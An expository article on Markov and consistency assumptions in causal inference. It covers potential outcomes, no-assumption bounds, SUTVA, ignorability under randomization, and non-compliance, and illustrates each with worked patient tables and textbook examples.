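# Markov assumptions that link observed data to counterfactual distributions in causal inference

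## Observed data and potential outcomes

Causal inference studies the consequences of actions, such as how many patients would recover if all of them took a drug and how many if none did. This question compares the same patients under two treatments, whereas descriptive statistics compare the patients who took the drug with those who did not. Because each patient receives only one treatment, inferring what would have happened from what did happen requires assumptions, usually of two kinds. Under consistency, a person's observed outcome is their potential outcome for the treatment they received. Markov assumptions are conditional independence assumptions that link the distribution of the unobserved outcomes to the distribution of the observed data.

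In 1923, Jerzy Splawa-Neyman (later Jerzy Neyman) introduced the framework in which statisticians state these assumptions. He developed it for field trials of crop varieties in a Polish paper, published in English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1990). Donald Rubin applied it to studies without random assignment in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), James Robins extended it to exposures that continue over time, where a person's condition both results from earlier exposure and influences later exposure.

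### Units, treatments and effects

A unit is whatever the treatment acts on, such as a patient, a plot of land, or a classroom. In *Causality*, a draft chapter of their textbook, Imbens and Rubin (2010) count one person at two different times as two units, because a headache in the evening may respond to aspirin differently from one in the morning.

A denotes the treatment a unit receives, with A = 1 for the drug and A = 0 for no drug, and Y denotes the outcome that follows. Each unit also has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), which are the outcomes it would have with and without the drug, respectively. Both are possible before treatment, but afterwards one is a fact and the other is counterfactual. Many papers nevertheless use "potential outcome" and "counterfactual" interchangeably, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference*.

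The individual effect is the difference Y(1) − Y(0) for one unit. Suppose the treatment is aspirin, and let Y = 1 if a person's headache is gone after an hour and Y = 0 if it is not. There are four possible cases. If the headache would go only with aspirin, the effect is 1. If it would go only without aspirin, the effect is −1. If it would go either way or stay either way, the effect is 0. Whether the person actually took the aspirin does not change which case holds, but it determines which of the two potential outcomes we observe.

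An effect is always relative to some alternative, and the alternative can be vague. Imbens and Rubin's example is the remark that a woman got a good job because she went to college. If she had not gone, she might have joined the military or an artists' colony. Until we specify which alternative we mean, neither her Y(0) nor the effect has a definite value.

Even when the alternatives are clear, nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) on the same unit, so nobody can observe the individual effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this obstacle its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, if a fourth grader spends the year in a new arithmetic program, we can observe the child's test score under that program but not the score the child would have had under the standard program. Splawa-Neyman had built the problem into his model of a field trial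 decades earlier. He imagined one urn for each crop variety, holding one ball for each plot, with the variety's potential yield on that plot written on the ball. Drawing a ball from one urn makes the balls for the same plot vanish from all the others.

People do learn about individual effects in ordinary life. Anyone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on believes that it would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland points out that this belief rests on an assumption, here that the lamp would have kept behaving as it did a moment ago. If the lamp had been flickering on and off all evening, one flick of the switch would be weak evidence that the switch turned it on. Holland calls this reliance on sameness, across time or across carefully matched units, the scientific solution to the fundamental problem. It works well for lamps and laboratory equipment but much less well for patients.

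What Holland calls the statistical solution gives up on the single unit and asks about a population. The average causal effect is the population mean of the individual effects, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean over all units. A mean of differences equals the difference of the means:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

Most of the subject depends on the identity E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The left side involves pairs of outcomes that are never observed together. On the right side, people who took the drug can supply information about E[Y(1)], and people who did not can supply information about E[Y(0)].

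The same split applies to distributions as well as means. The distribution of Y(1) in a population is how often each value of Y(1) occurs, and likewise for Y(0). The joint distribution is how often each pair of values (Y(0), Y(1)) occurs, so it contains more information than the two separate distributions. Hernán and Robins (2020), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with an invented family of twenty Greek gods and heroes who are candidates for a heart transplant. Ten would die if everyone had the operation and ten would die if no one did, so the distributions of Y(1) and Y(0) are identical and the average effect is zero. But the operation would kill six members of the family who would otherwise live, and save six who would otherwise die. A family in which the operation affected nobody could have the same two separate distributions and differ only in the joint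 distribution.

### A table with half its entries missing

Suppose half the patients in a large population with some illness receive a treatment, and 60% of the treated and 40% of the untreated recover. Let Y = 1 denote recovery. Suppose also that the records cover every patient, so these percentages have no sampling error. The ten patients below represent the whole population proportionally.

| Patient | A | Y | Y(0) | Y(1) |
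|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |

Every row has a question mark, no matter how many patients the table includes. This is why Wang and colleagues describe the potential outcomes framework as treating causal inference as a missing data problem.

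The recovery rate is 60% among the treated and 40% among the untreated, but the recorded data don't determine whether the treatment caused the 20-point difference. The question marks can be replaced in at least two ways that leave every recorded value unchanged. In the completion labelled "groups alike", the treated would have recovered at the untreated group's rate without treatment, and the untreated would have recovered at the treated group's rate with it, so the treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points. In the completion labelled "no effect", every patient would have had the same outcome with or without treatment.

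| Patient | A | Y(0), groups alike | Y(1), groups alike | Y(0), no effect | Y(1), no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

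If the treated and untreated groups are alike, the average effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the treatment affects no one, the average effect is 0, and the gap in recovery rates comes entirely from who got treated, because three of the five treated patients were going to recover anyway, compared with two of the five untreated. Wang and colleagues give the realistic example of a job-training program whose participants are more motivated than other people, and so more likely to find work whether or not they enroll. The same problem occurs in Hernán and Robins's observed data on the family of gods, where seven of the thirteen members who had a transplant died, compared with three of the seven who had none. That is a difference of about 11 percentage points in a population where the average effect is exactly zero.

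A little algebra brings out how much is missing. Let r₁ be the proportion of the untreated who would have recovered with treatment, and r₀ the proportion of the treated who would have recovered without it. Each group is half the population, so

E[Y(1)] = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × r₁ and E[Y(0)] = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × r₀,

and the average effect is 0.1 + 0.5 × (r₁ − r₀). The records fix the 0.1. They put no restriction at all on r₁ and r₀ beyond the fact that proportions lie between 0 and 1. If every untreated patient would have recovered with treatment and no treated patient would have recovered without it, the average effect is 0.6. In the opposite extreme it is −0.4. A treatment that does a great deal of good and a treatment that does serious harm are both compatible with the same complete set of records.

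A quantity is identified when the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. Hernán and Robins express the same idea by saying that an analyst can write an identified quantity as a function of the observed data. To show that a quantity is not identified, it is enough to produce two complete accounts of the population that agree on everything observable, satisfy the assumptions, and give the quantity different values. The two completions above do this for the average effect. Identification is distinct from estimation, which concerns how close one can get with a finite sample. Recruiting more patients reduces the error in the 60% and the 40% but does not narrow the possible values of r₁ and r₀.

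### Conditional independence

So r₁ and r₀ have to come from another source, usually an assumption that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, at least among people who are alike in certain respects. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds among units with the same value of the third.

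Shoe size and reading make a homely example. Imagine a school with equal numbers of six-year-olds and ten-year-olds. Of the six-year-olds, 10% have large shoes and 20% can read a newspaper. Of the ten-year-olds, 90% have large shoes and 80% can read a newspaper. Within each age, shoe size and reading have nothing to do with each other. Across the whole school they go together strikingly: 74% of the children with large shoes can read the newspaper, and only 26% of those with small shoes. A teacher who already knows a child's age learns nothing further about reading by looking at the child's feet. In symbols, with the sign ⊥ for independence and a vertical bar for "given",

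shoe size ⊥ reading | age.

The name "Markov" for such assumptions goes back to the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who studied chains of events in which the next step depends on the past only by way of the present. Given the present state, the future of such a chain is conditionally independent of its past. Causal graphs, which draw an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, extend the pattern from chains to networks. The causal Markov assumption, as Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) state it in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, is that each variable is independent of the variables not downstream of it, given its direct causes. Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020), in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, use "Markov" for conditional independence assumptions that link factual data to potential outcomes, and they include the simplest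 case, in which there is nothing to condition on. Their example of that case is a trial that assigns treatment by the flip of a coin, so that

A ⊥ Y(a) for each treatment a.

This formula means that the treated and untreated groups would recover at the same rate if they received the same treatment. Treatment can still be associated with observed recovery, and it will be if it changes the recovery rate. The "groups alike" completion satisfies the formula because Y(0) is 1 for two of the five patients in each group and Y(1) is 1 for three of the five in each. The "no effect" completion violates it. Outside trials, investigators more often assume the weaker version A ⊥ Y(a) | L, where L stands for measured covariates such as age or severity of illness. This version requires independence only among patients with the same L.

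In the table of ten patients, consistency justifies copying a treated patient's recorded outcome into the Y(1) column and an untreated patient's into the Y(0) column. Independence determines the recovery rates among the question marks, but not the individual values. If treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, the untreated would have recovered with treatment at the same rate as the treated did, so r₁ = 0.6, and by the same reasoning r₀ = 0.4. The average effect is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, which is the result of subtracting the observed recovery rates. Shpitser and colleagues write that, under these two assumptions, the observed data identify causal contrasts for the population but typically not effects on individuals. For example, in the "groups alike" completion, patients 1 and 2 would recover without treatment and patients 4 and 5 would not. If those entries are exchanged,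 every mean in the table stays the same and independence still holds, but the treatment now prevents patients 4 and 5 from recovering.

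## How consistency ties each observed outcome to a potential outcome

For a treatment with two levels, a single equation expresses consistency, the rule that justified copying recorded outcomes into the table of ten patients:

Y = (1 − A)·Y(0) + A·Y(1).

If a patient took the drug, A is 1, so the first term is zero and Y = Y(1). If the patient did not, A is 0, so the second term is zero and Y = Y(0). Wang and colleagues write this more briefly as Y = Y(A). They also warn that "consistency" has an unrelated meaning elsewhere in statistics, where a consistent estimator approaches the true value as the sample grows.

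The equation concerns individuals, but it carries over to groups. Among units that received a, Y and Y(a) are the same number for every unit, so they have the same distribution:

P(Y(a) = y | A = a) = P(Y = y | A = a).

The right side is a proportion that an analyst can calculate from the observed data. In the running example, the 60% recovery rate among the treated is therefore P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 1), and the 40% rate among the untreated is P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0). Consistency does not determine P(Y(a) = y | A ≠ a), the distribution of outcomes under a among people who received something else.

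Confusing a patient's outcome under the treatment they received with their outcome under a different treatment can be dangerous. Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, recount the case of a statistical model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely go home. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients because the hospital's policy was to admit asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care. The hospital's records were accurate about how asthmatics fare in intensive care, but the decision to send patients home depends on how they would fare without it.

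### Bounds from consistency alone

In the running example, P(Y(1) = 1) is 0.3 + 0.5 × r₁, where r₁ is the proportion of the untreated who would have recovered with treatment. Consistency gives the 0.3 but not r₁, so P(Y(1) = 1) can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Likewise, P(Y(0) = 1) can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. These two ranges give the limits of −0.4 and 0.6 on the average effect.

James Robins in 1989 and the economist Charles Manski in 1990 independently derived the general formula for such bounds, according to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014). These bounds are usually called no-assumption bounds. They are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions.

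For a binary outcome, the interval always has width 1. For example, a treated patient who recovered has Y(1) = 1, so the effect is 1 if they would not have recovered without treatment and 0 if they would have. The other three combinations of treatment and outcome work the same way.

| Record | Share of patients | Possible individual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 0.3 | 0 or 1 |
| Treated, did not recover | 0.2 | −1 or 0 |
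| Untreated, recovered | 0.2 | −1 or 0 |
| Untreated, did not recover | 0.3 | 0 or 1 |

Taking the lower value in every row gives an average of −0.4, and taking the higher value gives 0.6. Each patient's two possible effects differ by 1, so the two averages do too, whatever the recovery rates and however many patients took the treatment. Without any data, the average effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the records and consistency together halve the range. But because zero is a possible effect in every row, the interval always includes zero, and we can never tell from consistency alone whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

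Even a large difference between the groups can leave it unclear whether a treatment helps or harms. Richardson and colleagues use an invented study from Robins in which 1,400 patients with HIV chose to take the drug AZT and 600 did not, and 500 people died in each group. The death rates are 36% with AZT and 83% without it, a difference of −0.48, yet the bounds on the effect of AZT on the probability of death run from −0.7 to 0.3. The bounds narrow considerably under the fairly modest assumption that the people who chose AZT were at least as ill on average, so that under the same treatment they would have died at least as often as the others. The upper bound then drops from 0.3 to −0.48, so AZT must reduce the probability of death.

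For other outcomes, the width of the interval equals the difference between the largest and smallest possible values. The interval is unbounded when the outcome is unbounded.

### SUTVA and versions of treatment

The name "no-assumption bounds" is a slight exaggeration, because writing Y(a) presupposes that a unit has a single outcome under treatment a. Rubin pointed out in 1980 that this requires the unit's outcome not to depend on which treatments other units receive (no interference), and treatment a not to come in several versions that would give the unit different outcomes. Together, these conditions form the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which Richardson and colleagues rely on for their bounds.

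Authors differ on how consistency relates to SUTVA. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, uses the word for the condition about versions of treatment. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, treat consistency as a part of SUTVA distinct from that condition. In their account, the condition about versions makes Y(a) a single number, and consistency equates that number with the recorded outcome. Rubin's 1986 wording of SUTVA, quoted in *Regression and Causality* (2020), also requires the outcome to be the same whatever mechanism assigns the treatment. Evans's lecture notes, *Causal assumptions*, suggest judging the parts of SUTVA separately, which makes sense because they fail for different reasons.

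Obesity is the standard example of a treatment with several versions. Hernán and Robins imagine making Zeus gain 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but no fatal heart attack before 50 if he gains it by eating more. Because his outcome depends on how he gains the weight, "gain 20 kilograms" does not define a single value of Y(1).

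For treatments with multiple versions, VanderWeele and Hernán write Y(a, k) for the outcome under version k of treatment a, a notation that goes back to 2009 papers by Cole and Frangakis and by VanderWeele. If treatment 1 is surgery and a hospital has three surgeons, each patient has the potential outcomes Y(1, 1), Y(1, 2) and Y(1, 3). Y(1) can stand for all three if they are equal for every patient, a condition that VanderWeele named treatment-variation irrelevance. When they differ, consistency can still hold for each version, so that a patient of surgeon 2 has Y = Y(1, 2).

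Studying each surgeon separately would avoid the problem, but hospital data may not include who operated, and surgeon-specific effects may not answer the question of interest. A patient deciding whether to have surgery often cannot choose the surgeon, and a health service cannot give every operation to its best surgeon. For these purposes, VanderWeele and Hernán define Y(1) as Y(1, K(1)), where K(1) is the surgeon a patient would get on having surgery. This makes the average effect well defined, but it now depends on how the hospital matches patients with surgeons. Hernán and Robins describe two randomized trials with identical protocols and populations. In the first, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the second, the matching ignores risk, and many more patients die. Both trials give correct results, but for different versions of surgery.

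Even a precisely specified treatment may be missing from the data. Suppose investigators want to know the effect of a heart transplant by a surgeon who has done at least ten in the past five years, but every surgeon in their records has done between five and nine. Then no patient's recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the treatment they want to study, unless the extra experience makes no difference.

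Every description of a treatment omits some details, and most of these omissions are harmless. Hernán and Robins note that a study of exercise need not specify whether people run clockwise or counterclockwise around the park. Which details matter also depends on the outcome. How job applicants became heavy is irrelevant to whether an employer rejects them after seeing their photographs, but it may be very relevant to their heart health. Hernán and Robins leave it to experts to agree that a treatment is specified well enough, and they accept that later knowledge may overturn the agreement.

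Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that this standard excludes too much. It would stop researchers from counting states such as obesity, high blood pressure or carrying a BRCA1 mutation as causes, although epidemiologists have studied them successfully. The mutation is the weakest of these examples, because Hernán and Robins allow interventions that nobody can yet carry out and give genetic variants as an example. Obesity is a stronger example. It gives the objection force against anyone who denies that obesity causes heart disease, but much less against anyone who asks what a number for "the effect of obesity" refers to. A Belgian study, *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases* (2024), estimated how much chronic disease a reduction in body mass index would prevent.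 The study acknowledges that a single estimate assumes that every way of losing weight has the same effect on disease, and that this is unlikely to be true.

### Interference

Vaccination violates the other part of SUTVA. An unvaccinated child may stay healthy if all their classmates are vaccinated, because nobody brings the infection into the room, but might fall ill if the classmates are unvaccinated too. The child therefore has no single Y(0), and each potential outcome has to specify everyone's treatment. In a class of ten, each child has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 potential outcomes instead of two. The recorded outcome equals the potential outcome for the allocation that actually happened.

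Ignoring this can make an effective vaccine look useless. If nine children in a class of ten are vaccinated and the infection never enters the class, the unvaccinated child does as well as the others, so a comparison within the class shows no benefit. The relevant comparison is with a class in which nobody is vaccinated. Similar problems arise in education, where pupils in a new program may pass on what they learn to pupils outside it.

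Opinions differ on how much of an obstacle interference poses. In the blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, Andrew Gelman reports and agrees with Spiegelman's view that SUTVA is mostly unnecessary for valid causal inference, partly because analysts can now model spillovers directly. Such a model still needs assumptions about who affects whom, because a dataset contains at most one of a child's 1,024 potential outcomes.

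### Chosen and imposed treatments

An intervention may also change more than the treatment. Goetghebeur and colleagues (2020), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, give the example of breastfeeding and an infant's weight at three months. Some mothers who start breastfeeding continue for all three months, while others stop early or supplement with a bottle. Mothers whom a program persuaded to start may differ in these respects from mothers who chose to start. If so, the recorded weight of an infant whose mother chose to breastfeed may not equal the weight that infant would have had under the program.

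Random assignment doesn't rule this out. Patients who know they are getting a new drug may take better care of themselves or report their symptoms differently. Blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who has the drug and who has a placebo, is meant to prevent this. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, point out that even a large randomized trial can miss the causal effect for this reason if it lacks adequate control and blinding.

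They also propose a measure, K, of the bias from violations of consistency. For each person, the first difference is the chance of the outcome when the person comes to the treatment naturally minus the chance when someone imposes it. The second is the same difference for no treatment. K is the population average of the first difference minus the second. An investigator who has bounds on the difference between natural outcomes subtracts K from both bounds to get bounds on the causal effect.

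Knaeble and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on golfers playing a short hole. Golfers who use a putter for their second shot finish in two strokes or fewer 10% of the time, compared with 1% of those who use an iron. Better golfers putt more often because their first shot more often reaches the green. Under an assumption about how predictable each golfer's play is, the average advantage of putting lies between 5 and 43 percentage points after allowing for such background differences. But the ball's position also works like a version of the treatment, since a putt from near the hole is quite different from one farther away. If K were 5 points, the causal effect could be zero. The data don't determine K, so an investigator has to argue for a value from knowledge of the subject.

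### Assumption, definition or theorem

Although consistency can fail in all these ways, there are two respectable arguments for regarding it as a logical truth. One comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who analyzed counterfactuals in terms of possible worlds. On their account, as Hernán and Robins summarize it, Y(a) is the value of Y in the possible world that is closest to the actual world among those where the person receives a. If the person actually received a, that world is the actual one, so Y(a) = Y by definition.

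Cole and Frangakis (2009) and VanderWeele (2009) concluded that consistency is an assumption that excludes side effects of treatment on the outcome. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* (2010), Judea Pearl replied that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and holds even when different versions of a treatment have side effects.

The proof is short. A structural model gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it. Suppose covariates L affect both treatment and outcome, and treatment affects the outcome:

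A = f_A(L, ε_A) and Y = f_Y(L, A, ε_Y).

Shpitser and colleagues define potential outcomes in such a model by recursive substitution. To find Y(a), put a in place of A wherever A appears as a cause, and give every other cause the value it would have after that change. Treatment does not affect L here, so L keeps its actual value, and

Y(a) = f_Y(L, a, ε_Y).

For a unit that actually received a, A and a are the same, so

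Y = f_Y(L, A, ε_Y) = f_Y(L, a, ε_Y) = Y(a).

In larger systems the same substitution goes through one variable at a time.

The proof relies on assumptions already built into the model. The function f_Y and the error ε_Y must be the same whether the unit came to the treatment naturally or someone imposed it. Wang and colleagues call this property autonomy, meaning that an intervention replaces the equation for A and leaves the others unchanged. The breastfeeding program would violate it if mothers persuaded to start breastfeeding stopped sooner than those who chose to start on their own. The equation for Y also contains no other unit's treatment, which excludes interference. Finally, recursive substitution leaves A unchanged when someone sets the treatment to a. Shpitser and colleagues connect this with the claim that one could learn a unit's natural value of treatment, the treatment it was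 about to take, and then impose a different one an instant later.

Zeus's weight shows how the theorem can be true but of little help. Let A be his weight gain and L his diet and exercise. If he gained 20 kilograms by exercising less and then died, Y(20 kilograms) is death, by the theorem. But for a slimmer man, Y(20 kilograms) is his outcome if his weight went up while his diet and exercise stayed the same, and nobody knows how to bring that about. A doctor who changes his weight by changing his exercise also changes L, which leads to a different potential outcome. Consistency always holds within a structural model, but it is still an assumption that the model's Y(a) is the outcome of something a doctor could do.

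## Why random assignment makes treatment independent of the potential outcomes

Consistency alone leaves the average effect in the running example anywhere between −0.4 and 0.6. Ignorability, the assumption that A ⊥ Y(a) for each treatment a, reduces this range to a single number. Hernán and Robins call the same assumption exchangeability, because it means that two groups could have swapped treatments without changing the results. They imagine a trial in which coin flips divide a very large population into a white group and a grey group. The white group gets the treatment and 30% of its members die, while the grey group gets a placebo and 60% die. If the research assistants had misread their instructions and treated the grey group instead, the death rates would still have been 30% with treatment and 60% without, because only the coin flips determined who was in each group.

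### Potential outcomes versus observed outcomes

The formulas A ⊥ Y(a) and A ⊥ Y are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. The second means that the treated and untreated have the same distribution of observed outcomes.

Another experiment from Hernán and Robins satisfies ignorability but not A ⊥ Y. An experimenter stands on a sidewalk in Madrid and flips a coin whenever a pedestrian approaches, looking up on heads and straight ahead on tails. In their invented results, 55% of pedestrians look up when the experimenter does, and 1% when the experimenter doesn't. Some people are inclined to follow a stranger's gaze and others are not, but the coin is equally likely to land heads for both groups, so A ⊥ Y(a). The observed outcome still depends heavily on A, because the experimenter's looking up causes some pedestrians to look up.

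The reverse can happen when doctors give a useful drug to the sicker half of their patients:

| Group | Would recover without the drug | Would recover with the drug | Observed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker half, treated | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Healthier half, untreated | 50% | 70% | 50% |

Here A ⊥ Y holds because half of each group recovers, but ignorability fails because the groups would have had different recovery rates under the same treatment. The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both groups, yet their observed recovery rates are equal. Such a comparison can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. In another example from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves the risk of death, but people who take it die 1.5 times as often as people who don't, because doctors prefer to prescribe it to patients at high risk.

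### From the coin to independence

We can't check ignorability, A ⊥ Y(a), in the records as we can A ⊥ Y, because Y(a) is missing for everyone who received a different treatment. We have to argue for it from what we know about how people got their treatment. If treatment and a potential outcome were associated, we would expect one to affect the other, or something else to affect both. When a coin flip decides who gets treated, we have reason to reject all three explanations.

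The coin flip that assigns treatment doesn't affect the potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome a patient would have if they took the drug, and the coin only determines whether we see it. Hernán and Robins compare Y(a) to a person's genetic make-up, which also exists before the coin is flipped.

The potential outcomes, and the things that shape them, also have no effect on the coin flip that assigns treatment. Outside a randomized trial, a doctor may prescribe a drug because a patient looks frail, or a patient may ask for it because they are worried. But the coin has the same chance of landing heads whatever the patient's age, illness or hopes.

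Finally, the coin flip and the potential outcomes have no common cause. How the coin lands depends on its starting position, the flick of the thumb and the air in the room, none of which affects whether the patient would recover if treated or if untreated.

We need the causal Markov assumption, introduced earlier with causal graphs, to infer that two things are not associated from the fact that they have no causal connection. This is a premise about the world, since probability theory alone doesn't rule out a correlation between coin flips and illnesses that are causally unconnected. Philosophers often discuss Hans Reichenbach's closely related principle that if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause.

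In the structural equations from the discussion of consistency, Y(a) = f_Y(L, a, ε_Y). Since a is fixed, Y(a) can vary only with the covariates L and the error term ε_Y. Without random assignment, A = f_A(L, ε_A), so L affects both treatment and potential outcome. In a trial, a coin flip determines A instead. By the causal Markov assumption, the coin flip is independent of L and ε_Y jointly, so it is independent of any function of them, including Y(0) and Y(1).

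Haphazard human choice is a poor substitute for randomization. Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, quotes a letter in which the statistician Ronald Fisher imagined a test of telepathy. Fisher would choose the Queen of Diamonds and ask thousands of radio listeners to guess the card. He expected considerably more than one in 52 to be right, because people guess red cards more often than black ones. An experimenter with the same habit would also tend to choose a red card, so the choice and the guesses would have a common cause. Drawing the card from a shuffled deck would prevent that habit from affecting the choice.

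Selection can also make treatment depend on the potential outcomes, even when the coin is fair. Suppose a doctor knows that the next person to enter the trial will get the drug, and tells a frail patient to come back the next day. The enrolled patients who get the drug will then be hardier, on average, than those who don't. This is a good reason to hide each patient's assignment until they have enrolled.

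### The proof in two steps

With ignorability and consistency, the distribution of each potential outcome follows in two lines:

P(Y(a) = y) = P(Y(a) = y | A = a), by independence,

P(Y(a) = y | A = a) = P(Y = y | A = a), by consistency.

The first line replaces the whole population with the people who received a, which is valid because Y(a) has the same distribution in that group as in everyone else. The second line replaces their potential outcome with their observed outcome. An analyst can calculate the result from the data.

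The conditional probabilities are defined only if some people receive each treatment, a condition called positivity. Sandoval, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *On Nonasymptotic Confidence Intervals for Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, note that positivity and independence both hold by design in a randomized experiment. Randomization does not guarantee consistency, because it can't prevent patients from affecting one another or make several versions of a treatment equivalent.

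Now suppose a coin assigned the treatment in the running example. Then

P(Y(1) = 1) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = 0.6,

P(Y(0) = 1) = P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 0.4,

and the average effect is exactly 0.2. The "no effect" completion is no longer admissible, because in a very large population a coin would not put so many more of the patients who were going to recover anyway into the treated group.

The proof works for every value y, so it gives the full distribution of each potential outcome, including its median and its spread. Hernán and Robins point out that to get only the average effect, it is enough for the mean of Y(a) to be the same in both groups. If Y is blood pressure, for example, the groups could differ in how widely their potential blood pressures vary, and the difference between the observed means would still equal the average effect.

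### Each potential outcome and the pair

There are two versions of ignorability. Weak ignorability requires treatment to be independent of Y(0) and of Y(1), each taken separately. Strong ignorability requires it to be independent of the pair:

A ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1)).

Randomization justifies both the weak and strong versions of independence, because the coin flip is unrelated to anything about the patient, including the joint values of the two potential outcomes. The two-line proof uses only the weak version because it considers one treatment at a time.

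In the "groups alike" completion of the table, the treatment helps one patient in each group of five and harms nobody. After the exchange described earlier, between patients 1 and 2 and patients 4 and 5, it helps three of the treated and harms two. The same kind of exchange can be made among the untreated, so that patients 6 and 7 would not have recovered with treatment and patients 8, 9 and 10 would have.

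| Completion | Treated: helped, harmed | Untreated: helped, harmed | Weak version | Strong version | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups alike | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | holds | holds | 0.2 |
| Exchange among the treated only | 3, 2 | 1, 0 | holds | fails | 0.2 |
| Exchange in both groups | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | holds | holds | 0.2 |

In the middle row, treatment is independent of Y(0) and of Y(1) separately, but not of the pair, because only the treated group includes patients whom treatment would harm. Strong ignorability excludes this completion. When treatment and outcome are both binary, it adds exactly one restriction to the weak version. Wang and colleagues show this by counting dimensions. The joint distributions of three binary variables that satisfy the two separate independences form a five-dimensional set, and those that satisfy the joint independence form a four-dimensional one.

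This extra restriction tells us little about the treatment's effects on individuals. The first and last rows both satisfy strong ignorability and agree with every record, but in one the treatment helps 20% of patients and harms none, while in the other it helps 60% and harms 40%. Strong ignorability requires the pairs to have the same distribution in both groups but does not determine that distribution. As Wang and colleagues note, even a randomized experiment does not reveal the dependence between Y(0) and Y(1).

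### Non-compliance and missing outcomes

Random assignment determines only which treatment patients are told to take. They can fail to take it, or leave the trial before anyone records their outcome. Hernán and Robins therefore include full adherence and complete follow-up in their definition of an ideal trial.

Suppose a trial of a useless drug assigns 100 patients to the drug and 100 to nothing, and 50 patients in each group will recover whatever happens. Twenty of those assigned to the drug could be too ill to swallow it, and none of them recovers. Alternatively, everyone assigned to the drug could take it, but 20 who are not getting better blame it for their symptoms and drop out.

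| Comparison | Recovered, drug | Recovered, no drug |
|---|---|---|
| By treatment assigned, complete records | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| By treatment taken, if 20 cannot swallow it | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | 50 of 120 (42%) |
| Among patients who stay, if 20 drop out | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Ignorability holds for the treatment assigned, because a coin flip determined it, but not for the treatment taken, which depends on how ill the patients are. Comparing patients by assignment avoids this problem, but it estimates the effect of assigning the drug, whether or not patients take it. If the drug works and many patients skip it, that effect may be much smaller than the effect of taking it.

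Missing outcomes are harder to avoid, since investigators can't compare patients by assignment without knowing their outcomes. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a guide for cancer researchers, lists both non-adherence and attrition among the systematic errors that can undermine a randomized trial. Enrolling more patients doesn't reduce either. In the example, multiplying every number by a thousand leaves all the percentages unchanged.

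### Chance imbalance

Independence concerns the probabilities with which a procedure assigns treatments. It doesn't guarantee that the groups will be alike after any particular assignment. Suppose a trial randomly picks five of its ten patients for treatment, and the treatment does nothing. Five patients will recover either way and five will not. All 252 possible treated groups are equally likely, but none of them splits the five recovering patients evenly, because five is odd.

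| Gap between the groups' recovery rates, in either direction | Allocations | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 200 | 79% |
| 60 percentage points | 50 | 20% |
| 100 percentage points | 2 | 0.8% |

A 20-point gap in a ten-person trial is therefore no evidence that the treatment works, since a useless treatment always produces a gap at least that large. With 1,000 patients, half of whom will recover whether or not they are treated, the chance of a gap of 20 points or more is below one in a billion.

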